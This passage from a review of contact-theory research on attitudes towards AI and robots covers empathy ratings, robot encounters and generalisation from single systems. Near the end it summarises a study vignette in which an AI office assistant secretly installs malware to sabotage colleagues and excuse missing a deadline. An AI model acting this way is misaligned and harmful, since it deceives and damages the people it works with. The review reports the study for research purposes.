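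Festor and colleagues suggest that people may have become used to friendly AI text, or that the penalty seemed small because the researchers had selected the most human-sounding texts. Zhao's larger gap, from late 2025, counts against the first explanation. Rubin's participants were also reading about their own troubles, while Festor's were judging advice meant for somebody else, so the label may matter more to people who want comfort. Kleinert and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, also found that AI had an advantage only when they labelled it as human.

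### Prejudice or a reasonable belief

Readers who rate identical words lower because an AI wrote them may be prejudiced, or they may be responding to the fact that the author can change what the words mean. For example, "I know how you feel" may be true from a friend but false from a program. A prejudiced reader would presumably rate AI lower on everything, while a reader who doubts that machines can feel would do so only where feelings matter.

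Rubin and colleagues tested this by having the model write replies that emphasised understanding the person's feelings, sharing them or caring about them. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *It Feels Like AI Understands, But Do We Care?*, the label made almost no difference to how participants rated replies that showed understanding. Participants rated the sharing and caring replies as more empathic when they believed a human had written them. Zhao found a similar pattern, with no significant gap for understanding and larger gaps for sharing and caring. These results are more consistent with a belief about machines than with general hostility towards them.

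The wording of the questions matters too. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations as the advisee". A program doesn't live through situations such as a breakup, so a lower score for AI may be a sensible answer. The lower score for overall quality is harder to justify, because the advice was the same. It is the closest thing to prejudice in these experiments, though readers who can't check advice might reasonably discount a source they think makes mistakes.

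In both of Festor's experiments, people with more positive attitudes towards AI gave higher ratings. The analysis combined the ratings of all the texts, including those labelled as human, so this could reflect generous rating by people who like AI rather than prejudice among the others.

Some of the preference for humans has little to do with the reply. *The Value of Perceiving a Human Response*, an earlier version of Rubin's research, asked people how long they would wait for a human rather than get an immediate answer from an AI. Some were willing to wait up to two years, even for a human who would read their account but not reply. They apparently wanted another person to know what had happened to them, which an AI cannot provide by writing better replies.

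These studies measure how a message feels to people, who may accept practical help from a source even if they discount its sympathy. Festor and colleagues also describe a 2024 experiment by Reis and colleagues, with an older generation of AI, in which people were less willing to follow medical advice if they believed an AI had helped produce it. Willingness to follow advice is closer to reliance than an empathy rating, though whether people were right to hesitate depends on how good the advice was.

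If the penalty comes from prejudice, contact should reduce it. But contact gives people no good reason to change a belief that machines do not feel, because a system can produce caring sentences whether or not it feels anything. If the penalty shrinks after weeks of pleasant conversation, users may have lost a prejudice or started to anthropomorphise. To tell which, researchers would have to ask about competence and feelings separately, and compare the answers on competence with the system's record.

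### Telling users what an AI wants

People's beliefs about an AI's motives can change before they have any contact with it. In ASU News' *Friend or foe?*, the researchers Ed Finn and Pat Pataranutaporn describe an experiment with an earlier generation of conversational AI. Participants read a statement about the system's motives and then talked to it. Those who came to believe it had a caring motive tended to see it as more trustworthy, more empathetic and better at its job. The effect was stronger with the more sophisticated of the models.

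The statement about motives gave participants no information about accuracy, so their extra trust did not come from testing the system. In Lee and See's terms, they inferred the machine's performance from what they learned about its purpose. A company could produce overtrust in the same way by introducing its chatbot as caring.

Pataranutaporn also describes a feedback loop between users' beliefs and the AI's replies. A user who expects kindness may write more openly and get a more helpful answer. Some of the better performance that users perceived may therefore have been real, although it would depend on how they wrote and could disappear in a colder exchange.

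For contact research, the result means that people bring expectations to their first conversation with an AI. Finn mentions stories about killer robots and super-intelligence as one source of these expectations, and warns against approaching AI in "us-against-them terms". Such stories may partly shape what people expect of AI, as a history of conflict shapes what human groups expect of each other.

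### Contact through an AI

In many recent experiments that combine AI with contact theory, the AI stands in for a human group, and researchers measure what people think of that group rather than of the AI.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 American adults discuss a political issue with a chatbot in up to four exchanges. The chatbot played a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with the participant. For the comparison group, it played a member of the participant's own party and agreed with them. Compared with this group, talking to a chatbot that played an agreeing member of the other party made people 4.27 points warmer towards that party. It also reduced affective polarisation, the difference between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other, by 5.29 points from an average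 of 47.5. When 1,627 participants answered again at least a month later, these effects were gone.

People's feelings about millions of voters shifted briefly after they talked with a chatbot that was not one of those voters. We can infer little from this about their trust in the AI. Kim and colleagues call the chatbot a methodological tool, and use it because a researcher can set its party and its opinion independently. A participant could come away liking Republicans more without trusting chatbots more. The added warmth also doesn't show that the chatbot represented Republicans accurately, which someone relying on it to learn about them would need to know.

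An AI that people like less can also still improve their attitudes towards the people it represents. In *From Interaction to Attitude*, over two weeks, three chatbots told participants about "their" experience of depression. Participants found a cooperative chatbot more competent and likeable than one that only passed on information, but all three reduced stigma towards people with mental illness.

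Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026), in *GroupEnvoy*, built an agent that spoke for Chinese students in Japan, based on an earlier discussion among those students. Some Japanese students did a task with the agent, while others got the same material as a document. Most measures improved in both conditions, and the agent had no statistically significant advantage, although the estimates for anxiety and perspective-taking favoured it. Participants found it hard to picture individual Chinese students because the agent spoke for all of them at once, and some participants left the perspective-taking to the agent. Hata and colleagues note that people tend to treat an AI as a subordinate tool, which makes equal status difficult even when the AI represents people of equal status.

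An AI can also moderate a discussion between human groups. In *E-contact facilitated by conversational agents reduces interethnic prejudice and anxiety in Afghanistan*, Sahab, Haqbeen and colleagues (2024) put 128 Afghans into online groups of two Pashtuns and two Tajiks or Hazaras. Prejudice and anxiety fell more in groups with an AI moderator than in groups with no moderator. The agent belonged to no ethnic group, and Sahab and colleagues compare it to the supportive authority in Allport's theory. The study had no human moderator for comparison, so the result may reflect a benefit of moderation in general. The study also predates current chatbots.

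### How an AI differs from a member of a human group

Even when a user responds to an AI socially, the AI differs from any person in the contact experiments because one company can run many copies of the same model at once. This threatens the usual predictions about generalisation. In Chakraborty's experiment, only Hindus who met several Muslims changed their beliefs about Muslims in general. Ten conversations with copies of one model are closer to ten meetings with one person, so they provide little evidence about other companies' AI systems. They provide better evidence about the next copy of the same model than one person provides about another, although a copy with different instructions or a memory of different conversations may behave differently.

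A company can also update the model without changing the name users see. This threatens friendship potential, because some of what users learned in earlier conversations may then be out of date. Users who spent months learning where a chatbot makes mistakes may keep checking for errors that no longer occur and miss new ones. The prediction that long acquaintance makes people better judges of their partner is therefore less certain for AI, even if they remain fond of it after the update.

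Commercial ownership affects both common goals and the support of authorities. A user may want a correct answer, or to finish quickly, while the owner also wants the user to come back. Festor and colleagues warn that many AI tools are designed to maximise engagement and often give overly confident and overly empathic responses. Users can feel that they are cooperating fully with the chatbot even when the owner's aims differ from theirs. An owner that vouches for its product also profits from the user's trust, whereas the army that made Norwegian recruits share rooms had no such commercial interest.

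People and AI have no group history comparable to that of Pashtuns and Hazaras, whose conflict goes back to at least the 1880s. This matters because contact is predicted to work partly by reducing anxiety. Hata and colleagues trace anxiety between groups to the expectation that the other side will judge one badly. Someone who does not care what a chatbot thinks has little of this anxiety for contact to reduce. They may be relaxed from the first message, so contact might add little warmth. People who fear AI because of films or news about job losses do have anxiety to reduce, but they fear what AI will do, and a pleasant chat is weak evidence about that.

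Finally, an AI has no known stake in the relationship. Lowe's cricketers won or lost together, but as far as anyone knows, a chatbot that displays "we did it" loses nothing if the user fails. This weakens the prediction that cooperation builds trust, because part of the reason to trust a teammate is that the teammate will also suffer from a mistake. It also makes friendship one-sided, because a user can tell a chatbot about a divorce but the chatbot has no comparable secret to risk in return. In *AI-driven digital humans for E-contact*, which plans a study with animated AI characters, Manfredi, Puzella and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the process by which participants come to see each other as individuals is limited when one of them is not human.

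## Meeting a humanoid robot

In the most direct tests of contact theory on machines, researchers put a person in a room with a robot and then ask how the person feels about robots. The robot represents only itself or other machines, so any change in attitude is towards machines. Most of these experiments use Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, or its smaller relative Nao. People usually feel somewhat warmer towards robots afterwards, at least for the next few minutes. But the samples are small, and hardly any of the experiments let people find out how reliable the robot was.

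### Five minutes with Pepper

For *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots*, Sarda Gou, Webb and Prescott (2021) recruited 40 pairs of students and staff, mostly friends or couples, at a university in the north of England. Only three of the 80 participants had interacted with a humanoid robot before. In half of the pairs, chosen at random, one person spent up to five minutes pretending to shop for shampoo while the robot Pepper asked about their hair and recommended products. That person then recorded a video about the experience, and the other person watched it. Watching the video was a form of extended contact, which means learning that someone from one's own group gets on well with a member of another group.

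In the other 20 pairs, neither person met a robot. One friend answered the questionnaire twice and then recorded a video about a person they had recently met, such as a waiter or a taxi driver. The other friend watched that video.

The researchers measured stated attitudes with 14 items such as "I would feel uneasy if robots really had emotions", scored from 1 (most positive) to 5 (most negative). They measured automatic attitudes with an Implicit Association Test, in which people use two keys to sort silhouettes of humans and robots along with pleasant and unpleasant words. People who sort faster when robots share a key with unpleasant words get a higher score, which indicates a more negative attitude. People can't adjust their reaction times to please a researcher as easily as they can adjust their answers to a questionnaire.

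The table gives the average scores of the four groups, with 20 people in each. Lower scores are more favourable to robots.

| Group | Stated, before | Stated, after | Automatic, before | Automatic, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to Pepper | 2.82 | 2.48 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Watched a friend's video about Pepper | 2.75 | 2.74 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Watched a friend's video about a person | 2.72 | 2.64 | 0.44 | 0.34 |
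| No contact | 2.80 | 2.79 | 0.54 | no second test |

Talking to Pepper improved both stated attitudes (an effect size of 0.64) and automatic ones (0.68). The friend's video about Pepper improved only automatic attitudes (0.56). Each effect size is a group's average change divided by the spread of the changes within that group, so these figures are not comparable with those for contact between human groups. Subtracting the no-contact group's change in stated attitudes from the change after talking to Pepper, then dividing by the spread of individual scores, gives an effect of about 0.53 standard deviations.

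That is still about four times the 0.13 that Lowe found in registered experiments that compared a contact programme between human groups with no programme. Perhaps people change their minds about robots more easily, since few have met one. But small unregistered experiments on human groups also tended to report large effects. A simple difference between two groups of 20 people has to reach about 0.64 standard deviations to count as significant.

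There was also little prejudice to remove, because all four groups started slightly on the favourable side of the midpoint. Sarda Gou's doctoral thesis, *Attitudes towards social robots and how they are affected* (2020), which includes a review of earlier studies, likewise found that people typically have slightly positive attitudes towards robots.

### Problems with the comparisons

Sarda Gou and colleagues used before-and-after tests within each group to conclude that direct contact worked and the video did not. But a significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another do not establish that the two groups changed by different amounts. For stated attitudes, the researchers did compare the amount of change across all four groups and found a difference (p = 0.018), but that test does not show which groups differed.

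The evidence on automatic attitudes is weaker. The no-contact group took the sorting test only once, so its scores don't measure how much people improve on a second attempt. The group that watched a video about a person did take it twice, and its score fell by 0.10. The score fell by 0.16 in the group that watched a video about Pepper and by 0.19 in the group that talked with Pepper. Seeing the robot on video may therefore account for only 0.06 of the change, and talking with it for 0.09. Practice at the test could explain much of the rest.

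The researchers also report that people who watched the video about Pepper ended with significantly better automatic attitudes than the no-contact group. But 0.13 of the 0.29 gap between the groups existed before the video.

The follow-up experiment had 46 participants and a preregistered plan. It used Nao instead of Pepper and films instead of shampoo. It tested only the effect of a friend's video, not the effect of talking to a robot, which had produced the most convincing result in the first experiment. The friends who recorded the videos did talk to Nao, but only after the researchers had finished measuring their attitudes. The video again showed no effect on stated attitudes. Automatic scores improved from 0.56 to 0.38 among those who watched it, an effect size of 0.51, but the control group again has only one score on that test, so practice remains a possible explanation.

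Sarda Gou suggests several reasons why the video might change only automatic attitudes. It may have influenced people without their noticing, or they may have resisted what they saw as an attempt to persuade them. Automatic attitudes may also be less stable than stated ones, in which case the improvement might not last. In both experiments, the researchers measured attitudes only immediately after contact, so it is unclear how long any of the changes lasted. In the Mexican experiment with political opponents, the benefit of equal status appeared only later.

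The experiments also cannot show which of Allport's conditions mattered, if any did, because the researchers did not vary them. Pepper and the participant cooperated toward a common goal, choosing a shampoo, but as shop assistant and customer they did not have equal status. The three researchers disclose that one of them, Prescott, was also a director and shareholder of a company that develops social robots.

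### Five questions each

Pettigrew's additional condition, friendship potential, requires fairly personal contact. In *'Human-Robot (Fast) Friendship' as a Tool to Improve Attitudes Towards Robots and Beyond*, Bagci, Akay and colleagues (2026) adapted an exercise that psychologists have used to bring members of different ethnic groups closer. In the original, two people take turns asking each other increasingly personal questions. The new version replaced one of them with a Pepper robot named Doğa. In *My robot friend*, a pilot with 28 students, those who did the exercise felt more positive emotions towards robots and saw them as warmer and more like humans. Researchers have run similar exercises with chatbots.

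In the main experiments, the participant and Doğa asked each other five questions. Doğa asked everyone the same questions, while participants chose theirs from a list of eight. An experimenter in another room operated the robot, which gave answers the researchers had prepared. Before asking each question, Doğa turned towards a list on the table so that it would seem to choose the question spontaneously.

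The first experiment randomly assigned 103 Turkish students to either this exercise or no contact. Those who did the exercise felt warmer towards social robots, by about 0.47 standard deviations. They also reported more trust (about 0.67), sympathy (0.73) and respect (0.64), and were more willing to attribute thoughts and feelings to robots (0.57), but they were not significantly less anxious.

The second experiment had 148 participants from the wider community, with an average age of 36. It added a third group, who spent a couple of minutes filling in a consent form while Doğa stood silently facing them. This time, attitudes towards social robots did not differ significantly between the groups. But people who had done the exercise scored about a point higher on a seven-point trust scale than those with no contact, and about three-quarters of a point higher on sympathy. Anxiety again did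 not differ significantly. Sitting in a room with the silent robot had no detectable effect.

Recruitment may partly explain why attitudes improved only among the students. Bagci and colleagues advertised the first experiment as a chance to help develop a social robot, and the second as a study of communication, with no mention of robots. Students who signed up to help with a robot may have been more inclined to like the one they met.

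The silent robot was a useful comparison, but it cannot show that sharing personal information made the difference. People who did the exercise also had a conversation, and an impersonal one might have worked as well. Bagci and colleagues acknowledge this and propose comparing the exercise with one in which the person and the robot exchange only facts. Both experiments also lasted only one session, although friendship potential depends partly on meeting repeatedly.

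### What people trusted Doğa with

Trust was the most consistent result, rising in both experiments. Only 49 of the students answered the trust questions, which a technical error had left out at first. The trust scale specifically measured how willing people would be to disclose things about themselves to a robot and trust it with personal information. One statement was "I would be able to trust a robot as much as any other person".

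Confiding in a robot is a form of trust, because a secret can do harm if it gets out, but it differs from believing that the robot's advice is correct. Doğa gave no advice and did no task at which it could fail, so there was no record of reliability to compare with people's trust. If someone's score rose by a point, the experiments don't show whether that person was correcting undertrust or developing overtrust.

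An experimenter was controlling Doğa from another room, so people's trust may have been partly misplaced. Anyone who opened up because the robot seemed to be acting on its own was mistaken.

Researchers call this a Wizard of Oz study. It gives every participant a similar conversation and prevents many of the failures the robot might have on its own, such as mishearing a question. People would need to see those failures to learn where a robot is unreliable. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) observe that researchers rarely examine how trust forms when a robot is fully autonomous. They ran an in-person pilot in which people worked with a robot that had no hidden operator.

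The Pepper robot in the shampoo experiment had no operator, but it still followed a program written for that one conversation. A robot with a current language model can answer questions its designers never anticipated, and can also give convincing wrong answers. Results from scripted robots may therefore not apply to it.

### Sympathy and anxiety

Contact between human groups seems to work largely by lowering anxiety and increasing empathy. Doğa had a clear effect only on empathy. The students' anxiety differed in the expected direction, but the difference of about 0.23 standard deviations was too small for an experiment of that size to detect reliably.

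Bagci and colleagues suggest that meeting a robot for the first time may be exciting enough to keep people tense, and that answering personal questions may also make them anxious. The wording of the scale may matter too. It asked how nervous, anxious or awkward people would feel in a room with only robots, and five friendly questions from Doğa may have done little to make that prospect less strange.

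Wullenkord, Fraune and colleagues (2016), in *Getting in touch*, had people look at or touch a Nao robot, or imagine doing so. Nearly every form of contact reduced negative emotions compared with no contact. But among people who already felt negatively about robots, contact sometimes made attitudes worse. This is a serious problem for using contact to reassure people, because it can backfire with those who most need reassurance.

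Anxiety may also matter less with robots than with other people. An earlier analysis of five studies, which Bagci and colleagues cite, found that positive emotions were better than negative emotions at predicting people's willingness to interact with robots.

Bagci and colleagues used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step, to examine how the exercise might improve attitudes. In the community sample, the exercise raised sympathy by 0.75 points, and each additional point of sympathy was associated with about 7.3 points more warmth towards social robots on a scale from 0 to 100. Multiplying the two gives an indirect effect of about 5.5 points. The indirect effect through trust was about 2.1 points (1.05 × 1.98) and was not statistically significant. In an exploratory analysis, they also found a significant indirect effect of 2.4 points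 through a path in which the exercise raised trust, trust raised sympathy and sympathy raised warmth.

Among the students, the indirect effect through positive emotions was about 7.0 points. In a separate analysis of the 49 who answered the trust questions, the indirect effect through trust was about 7.6 points. The exercise also increased anthropomorphism, but the indirect effect through it was almost zero (0.4 points), so people apparently did not have to see robots as more human to like them more.

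Only the first half of each calculation is experimental, because the researchers could randomly assign who talked to Doğa but not who felt sympathy. The link between sympathy and warmth is therefore a correlation, and people may have reported more sympathy because they already felt warmer. Bagci and colleagues think this unlikely but accept that they can't rule it out. Participants also rated their warmth before they answered the questions about sympathy and trust.

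The sympathy and warmth ratings may also reflect nearly the same thing. The questionnaire asked people how much sympathy they felt towards robots, which could mean compassion or fondness. If most people took it to mean fondness, we would expect those who reported more sympathy to give robots warmer ratings too.

These limits matter most in the community sample, where the exercise had no significant overall effect on attitudes. Bagci and colleagues still conclude that the exercise improved attitudes through trust and positive emotions in both experiments. A significant indirect effect shows that the exercise increased trust and positive emotions, which tend to accompany positive attitudes, but this is weaker evidence than an improvement in the attitudes themselves.

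The results for human groups show that an indirect effect can be misleading on its own. The exercise had a positive indirect effect on feelings towards elderly, disabled and homeless people through sympathy for robots (1.9 points) and a negative one through trust in robots (−2.9 points), but overall these feelings did not change significantly.

### From one robot to others

Haggadone, Banks and Koban (2021), in *Of robots and robotkind*, had people interact with either a human or a large humanoid robot. Before and after, they measured social distance, which is how close a relationship someone would accept with members of a group. They concluded that people see robots as a social group separate from humans, and that meeting one robot can override prejudice against robots as a group. Comparing the robot with a human partner, rather than with no contact, helps account for the possibility that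 a pleasant conversation with anyone might put people in a generous mood.

Bagci and colleagues found a narrower effect. The students' warmer feelings extended beyond Doğa to "social robots", but not clearly to industrial robots or robots in general. Average warmth towards those two groups was 65.6 among students who did the exercise and 62.5 among those with no contact. In the community sample, the averages were 69.0 and 64.2. Neither difference was significant. The limited spread may be reasonable, because one conversation with a social robot provides little evidence about industrial robots.

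*Pop-Up Encounters with Spot* (Park, Van de Zande and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, which surveyed 753 visitors to a free exhibition in an American shopping mall. Visitors drove Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot that looks nothing like a person, for about four minutes on average. The driving area was decorated as a factory, home, hospital or disaster site, depending on the week.

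Before and after driving, people rated how comfortable they would feel encountering a robot in each of five settings. Comfort rose in all five, including settings other than the one in which they had driven. The increases ranged from 0.19 points (in an office) to 0.46 points (outdoors or at a disaster site) on a five-point scale.

The Spot study had no control group. Visitors answered the same questions twice within minutes, and most had presumably enjoyed themselves in between, so some of the improvement may reflect a good mood or a wish to please the staff. Those who watched others drive while they queued were no more comfortable with robots before their own turn than those who hadn't watched. This is consistent with the silent-robot experiment, and merely seeing a robot seems to do little. If driving Spot did improve attitudes, it did so without equal status, since the visitors were in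 control.

Park and colleagues also asked how well the robot would work in each setting, which is closer to measuring trust in its abilities than asking about comfort is. Ratings increased most for homes, offices and hospitals, where they had started lower. But visitors had seen Spot only in an area of about four metres by five, with staff ready to press an emergency stop. The robot also stepped over low obstacles and avoided tall ones without instruction from the driver. A short drive there is reasonable evidence that Spot can cross a cluttered floor, but almost no evidence that it would be useful in a hospital. The study did not test whether the new ratings were more accurate than the old ones.

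### Robots that people only imagine or watch

Most people have few chances to meet a robot, so researchers have also tested substitutes. One is imagined contact, in which a person mentally rehearses meeting a member of another group. Wullenkord and Eyssel (2019), in *Imagine how to behave*, asked people to imagine a task with a robot before doing a real one. People whose imagined task resembled the real one rated the interaction more highly than those who had imagined a different task. They also behaved more sociably towards the robot, though they did not spend more time in total on sociable behaviour.

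Wullenkord and Eyssel had expected this because rehearsing the meeting gives people a script for it. If that explanation is right, imagined contact helps people partly by preparing them for what to do, and it can do so without making them like robots more. Imagining that they catch a robot in a mistake might also prepare people to check its work.

Films and written stories offer another substitute. Stein and Banks (2023), in *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models*, studied positive and negative portrayals as "parasocial" contact, a one-sided encounter through media. Many of the participants' beliefs and attitudes stayed the same, but the portrayals slightly changed how they thought humanoid robots work and how much distance they wanted to keep from them.

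*How multimodal narrative and visual representations of human-like service robots shape attitudes* (2025) found larger effects. Videos and short written scenes about human-like service robots reduced negative attitudes by 0.41 standard deviations. They also increased people's sense of connection with the robots by 0.84, on the same scale that Sarda Gou and colleagues had used to measure closeness between friends. The friends' videos in the earlier experiments had no detectable effect on stated attitudes, perhaps because they showed only a friend talking about a robot.

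The gap between 0.41 and 0.84 is a reason to measure closeness and trust separately. People felt much more connected to robots they had never met and whose mistakes they had never had a chance to see.

### When Pepper gives bad advice

In a recent experiment that varied how well a robot behaved, described in *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues had 50 young men talk and make decisions with Pepper. George Mason University's *When robot breaks your trust your brain knows it* reports that each man spent about two and a half hours with the robot, and that the conversations went smoothly at first. Pepper sometimes gave sound advice, and at other times interrupted or pushed illogical suggestions. It gestured, nodded and made eye contact with some of the men, but stayed still with others.

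Four of the researchers describe the results in *When expressive humanoid robots are awkward, people become wary* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026). Whether or not the robot was expressive, its errors reduced the men's stated trust and its influence on their decisions. The expressive robot's errors also increased activity in brain regions that people use to work out what others intend. This increase was linked to a rise in oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in bonding. The more oxytocin rose, the less the men trusted the robot and the less often they took its advice.

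The expressive robot's lifelike manner did not protect it when it made mistakes. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the men's stated trust fell for both versions of Pepper, but the fall was reflected in their behavior only for the expressive one. This seems to conflict with the finding that both versions lost influence. Perhaps the men who lost the most trust in the still version were not the ones who stopped following it.

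The experiment comes closer to testing calibration than the contact experiments do, because it measured trust and advice-taking separately and varied the quality of the robot's behaviour. The men's trust fell when Pepper's behaviour got worse, as it should have. But the errors included interruptions as well as bad advice, and some of the men may have stopped listening because of the interruptions, which were not evidence that the next suggestion would be wrong.

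## From one chatbot to AI in general

People who talk to the robot Pepper seem to feel warmer towards social robots, but not clearly towards other kinds of robot. Far more people have talked to a chatbot, and "AI" covers a much wider range of systems than "robot" does, from homework helpers to software that reads X-rays or ranks job applicants. A well-calibrated user would apply lessons from one system to another only to the extent that the two are similar. In the few experiments so far, pleasant conversations changed people's views of other AI very little. Stories about an AI doing wrong changed them more, although reading a story is not the same as having a bad experience.

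### A first conversation

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment from April 2023, when many people had little or no experience of chatbots. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model now several generations old. The others had no conversation.

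Talking to the chatbot made people less afraid of it and made them enjoy it more. It also made them more critical of what it could do, a view Schmidt and colleagues describe as more realistic. GPT-3.5 often made things up, so people were probably right to become more critical. A study that measured only their feelings about the chatbot, or only their opinion of its abilities, would have missed that the two moved in opposite directions.

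Little of the change spread to other AI. Schmidt and colleagues also asked about AI in medicine, recruitment and government. Fear fell for familiar, concrete uses such as medicine, but not for more abstract or speculative ones. People's hopes for what AI might do for society stayed the same.

The change that did spread is hard to justify as calibration, because people learn almost nothing from a few minutes with GPT-3.5 about whether a hospital's diagnostic software works. Perhaps people imagined asking a chatbot about their symptoms, in which case the conversation was at least somewhat relevant.

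### Five evenings with ChatGPT

One short conversation may be too little to change a general attitude. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026) reports a longer experiment with 52 undergraduates in Singapore. In random order, they spent one working week talking to ChatGPT (then running GPT-4o) as a friend for at least five minutes each evening, and another week writing a journal instead. Everyone started the chat with the same prompt, which made ChatGPT's replies friendly, and then talked about whatever they liked.

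The students filled in a questionnaire at the end of each week. The table shows their average scores.

| Measure | After a week of ChatGPT | After a week of journaling |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived empathy (0 to 100) | 67.8 | 51.6 |
| How alive AI seems (1 to 5) | 3.28 | 3.00 |
| General attitude towards AI (1 to 5) | 3.37 | 3.40 |
| Trust in AI (1 to 5) | 3.30 | 3.25 |
| Likeability (1 to 5) | 3.73 | 3.77 |
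| Perceived intelligence (1 to 5) | 3.70 | 3.70 |

Only the first two differences are statistically significant. The students thought AI more empathic after talking to it, but they did not trust it more or like AI in general any better. Unlike the trust scale in the Doğa experiments, this one was partly about accuracy and included the statement "I can count on it to be correct all the time". Friendly chat about one's day gives no reason to agree with that statement, and the students apparently didn't treat the chat as evidence of accuracy.

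The wording of the questionnaire may partly explain the gap in empathy. One item was "The system understood my intentions", which is easy to answer about a chat that finished that evening. Students who had spent the week typing into a Word document had to recall some other experience with AI or guess.

The bigger problem is that the researchers took no measurements before the first week, so the 16-point gap in empathy could mean that ChatGPT raised the score, that journaling lowered it, or both.

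The missing baseline also makes the lack of a difference in attitudes harder to interpret. Of the 52 students, 27 talked to ChatGPT first. If that week had permanently improved their opinion of AI, their scores would have been just as high on the journaling questionnaire a week later. The two-day break between the weeks might be long enough for a mood to pass, but not for an opinion to change back. So the result is better evidence against a temporary effect than against a lasting one.

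Comparing the two groups after the first week alone would avoid this problem, but with 27 students in one group and 25 in the other, a difference would have to reach about 0.56 standard deviations to be statistically significant. The students may also have been using ChatGPT for years, so they were unlikely to learn much about it from another 25 minutes.

### A mistake in Arkansas

In 2016 the state of Arkansas used an algorithm to recalculate how much home care disabled residents would receive. It cut one woman's care from 56 hours a week to 32, with no explanation. She had cerebral palsy. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, used a news article about this case to test how far people generalise from one failure. Half of the participants read that an algorithm had calculated the hours, and the other half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another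 algorithm, or another person, doing the same job in Kentucky was to get the calculations wrong.

On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about as large among people who worked or had trained in technology, who averaged 5.30 and 4.78 after reading an article about false fraud accusations in Michigan. In another experiment, people who did well on a quiz about AI and algorithms showed a similar gap to those who did badly.

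Longoni and colleagues attribute the gap to outgroup homogeneity, the tendency to see members of other groups as more alike than members of one's own. Participants rated algorithms as more similar to each other than people in the same job (5.60 versus 4.46). Telling participants that states use different contractors, whose algorithms have very little in common, nearly closed the gap. The algorithm's rating fell from 5.28 to 4.64, compared with 4.45 for the person.

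However, people may think that algorithms are alike without seeing them as a social group. Longoni and colleagues asked 300 people to what extent various algorithms and human officials belonged to the same group as they did. The algorithms averaged 1.86 out of 7 and the humans 5.34, which the researchers take as evidence that people see algorithms as an outgroup. But a dishwasher would presumably score about as low. People may expect two algorithms to be alike because both are manufactured products, just as they would expect two dishwashers to be alike.

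The design also has a gap, because everyone in these experiments read about a failure. A high rating for the second algorithm could therefore reflect what people thought of algorithms before they read the article. In several of the experiments, Longoni and colleagues told everyone that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are wrong. That reduces the problem, but people could still assume that algorithms make more than their share of those errors.

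These experiments predate the spread of chatbots and concern software that few people deal with directly. Their finding about contractors may also need updating. Longoni and colleagues could reasonably call it a mistake to generalise from Arkansas to Kentucky, because different agencies used different systems. But many of today's products run on the same few models, so one product's failure can be good evidence about another company's product.

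### An assistant that sabotages its colleagues

Unlike the benefits experiments, *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) included a comparison story in which nothing goes wrong. Participants, all in the United States, read about an assistant in an office with an important deadline. In one version, the assistant downloads malicious software onto company equipment so it can blame the damage for falling behind. Its colleagues' work suffers and many are reprimanded. In the other, it downloads ordinary software and everyone gets on with their work.

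The first experiment had 720 participants. The assistant was either a chatbot or a human, and people judged both that assistant and assistants of the same kind in general. In the second, which had 684 participants, the assistant was called Ezal, a name that had sounded neither especially human nor especially artificial to people in an earlier test. Participants judged Ezal, all AIs and all humans.

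The table shows people's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, of how likely each was to behave immorally. The questions included whether it would "do something illegal even if an authority figure told them not to".

| Who was judged | Nothing went wrong | Sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chatbot | 2.63 | 4.53 | +1.90 |
| Chatbot assistants in general | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| The human assistant | 2.67 | 5.30 | +2.63 |
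| Human assistants in general | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| Ezal, an AI | 2.38 | 5.17 | +2.79 |
| All AIs | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Ezal, a human | 2.70 | 5.58 | +2.88 |
| All humans | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

In the first experiment, blame spread to both groups of assistants. It spread somewhat further among chatbots, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.07). In the second experiment, blame spread from one AI to all AIs by about 0.8 standard deviations, but did not detectably spread from one human to all humans. People who read about the AI's sabotage were also less inclined to think AIs deserve to be treated well (3.65, compared with 4.28 among those who read the harmless version).

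Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard, though it applies only to how far people's opinions moved. Even after reading about the sabotage, people thought AIs in general were less likely to behave immorally than humans in general (3.61 versus 4.15).

It may also be reasonable for people to generalize more from one AI than from one person. Adults have known hundreds of people and heard about thousands more, so they learn nothing new about humanity from one dishonest office worker. They know far less about how AIs behave, so one example should change their views more. Manoli and colleagues similarly suggest that people do not yet have enough experience of AI to hold stable moral views about it. Comparing AI with a human group that participants know little about would show whether they are being unfair to AI or are just unfamiliar with it.

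Unlike the first experiment, the second gave Ezal a name, used much broader groups, and had everybody rate both AIs and humans. Any of these differences might explain why blame stopped spreading among humans. The broader group seems the most likely reason, since "all humans" started so much higher than "human assistants". But breadth alone cannot fully explain the change, because the group of AIs became broader too.

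Participants in both experiments judged a character in a story. They did not use the assistant, and the questions were about its morals, not about whether they would accept its answers. Someone could think worse of AIs in general after reading about Ezal and still use a chatbot that afternoon. (How people react when their own adviser makes a mistake is a separate question.)

### Whether bad contact outweighs good

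An account of deliberate sabotage is far more dramatic than five minutes of small talk, so comparing these results with those from the friendly conversations doesn't show that only bad experiences with one AI affect views of AI in general. A fair comparison would need an equally striking story about an AI that behaves well.

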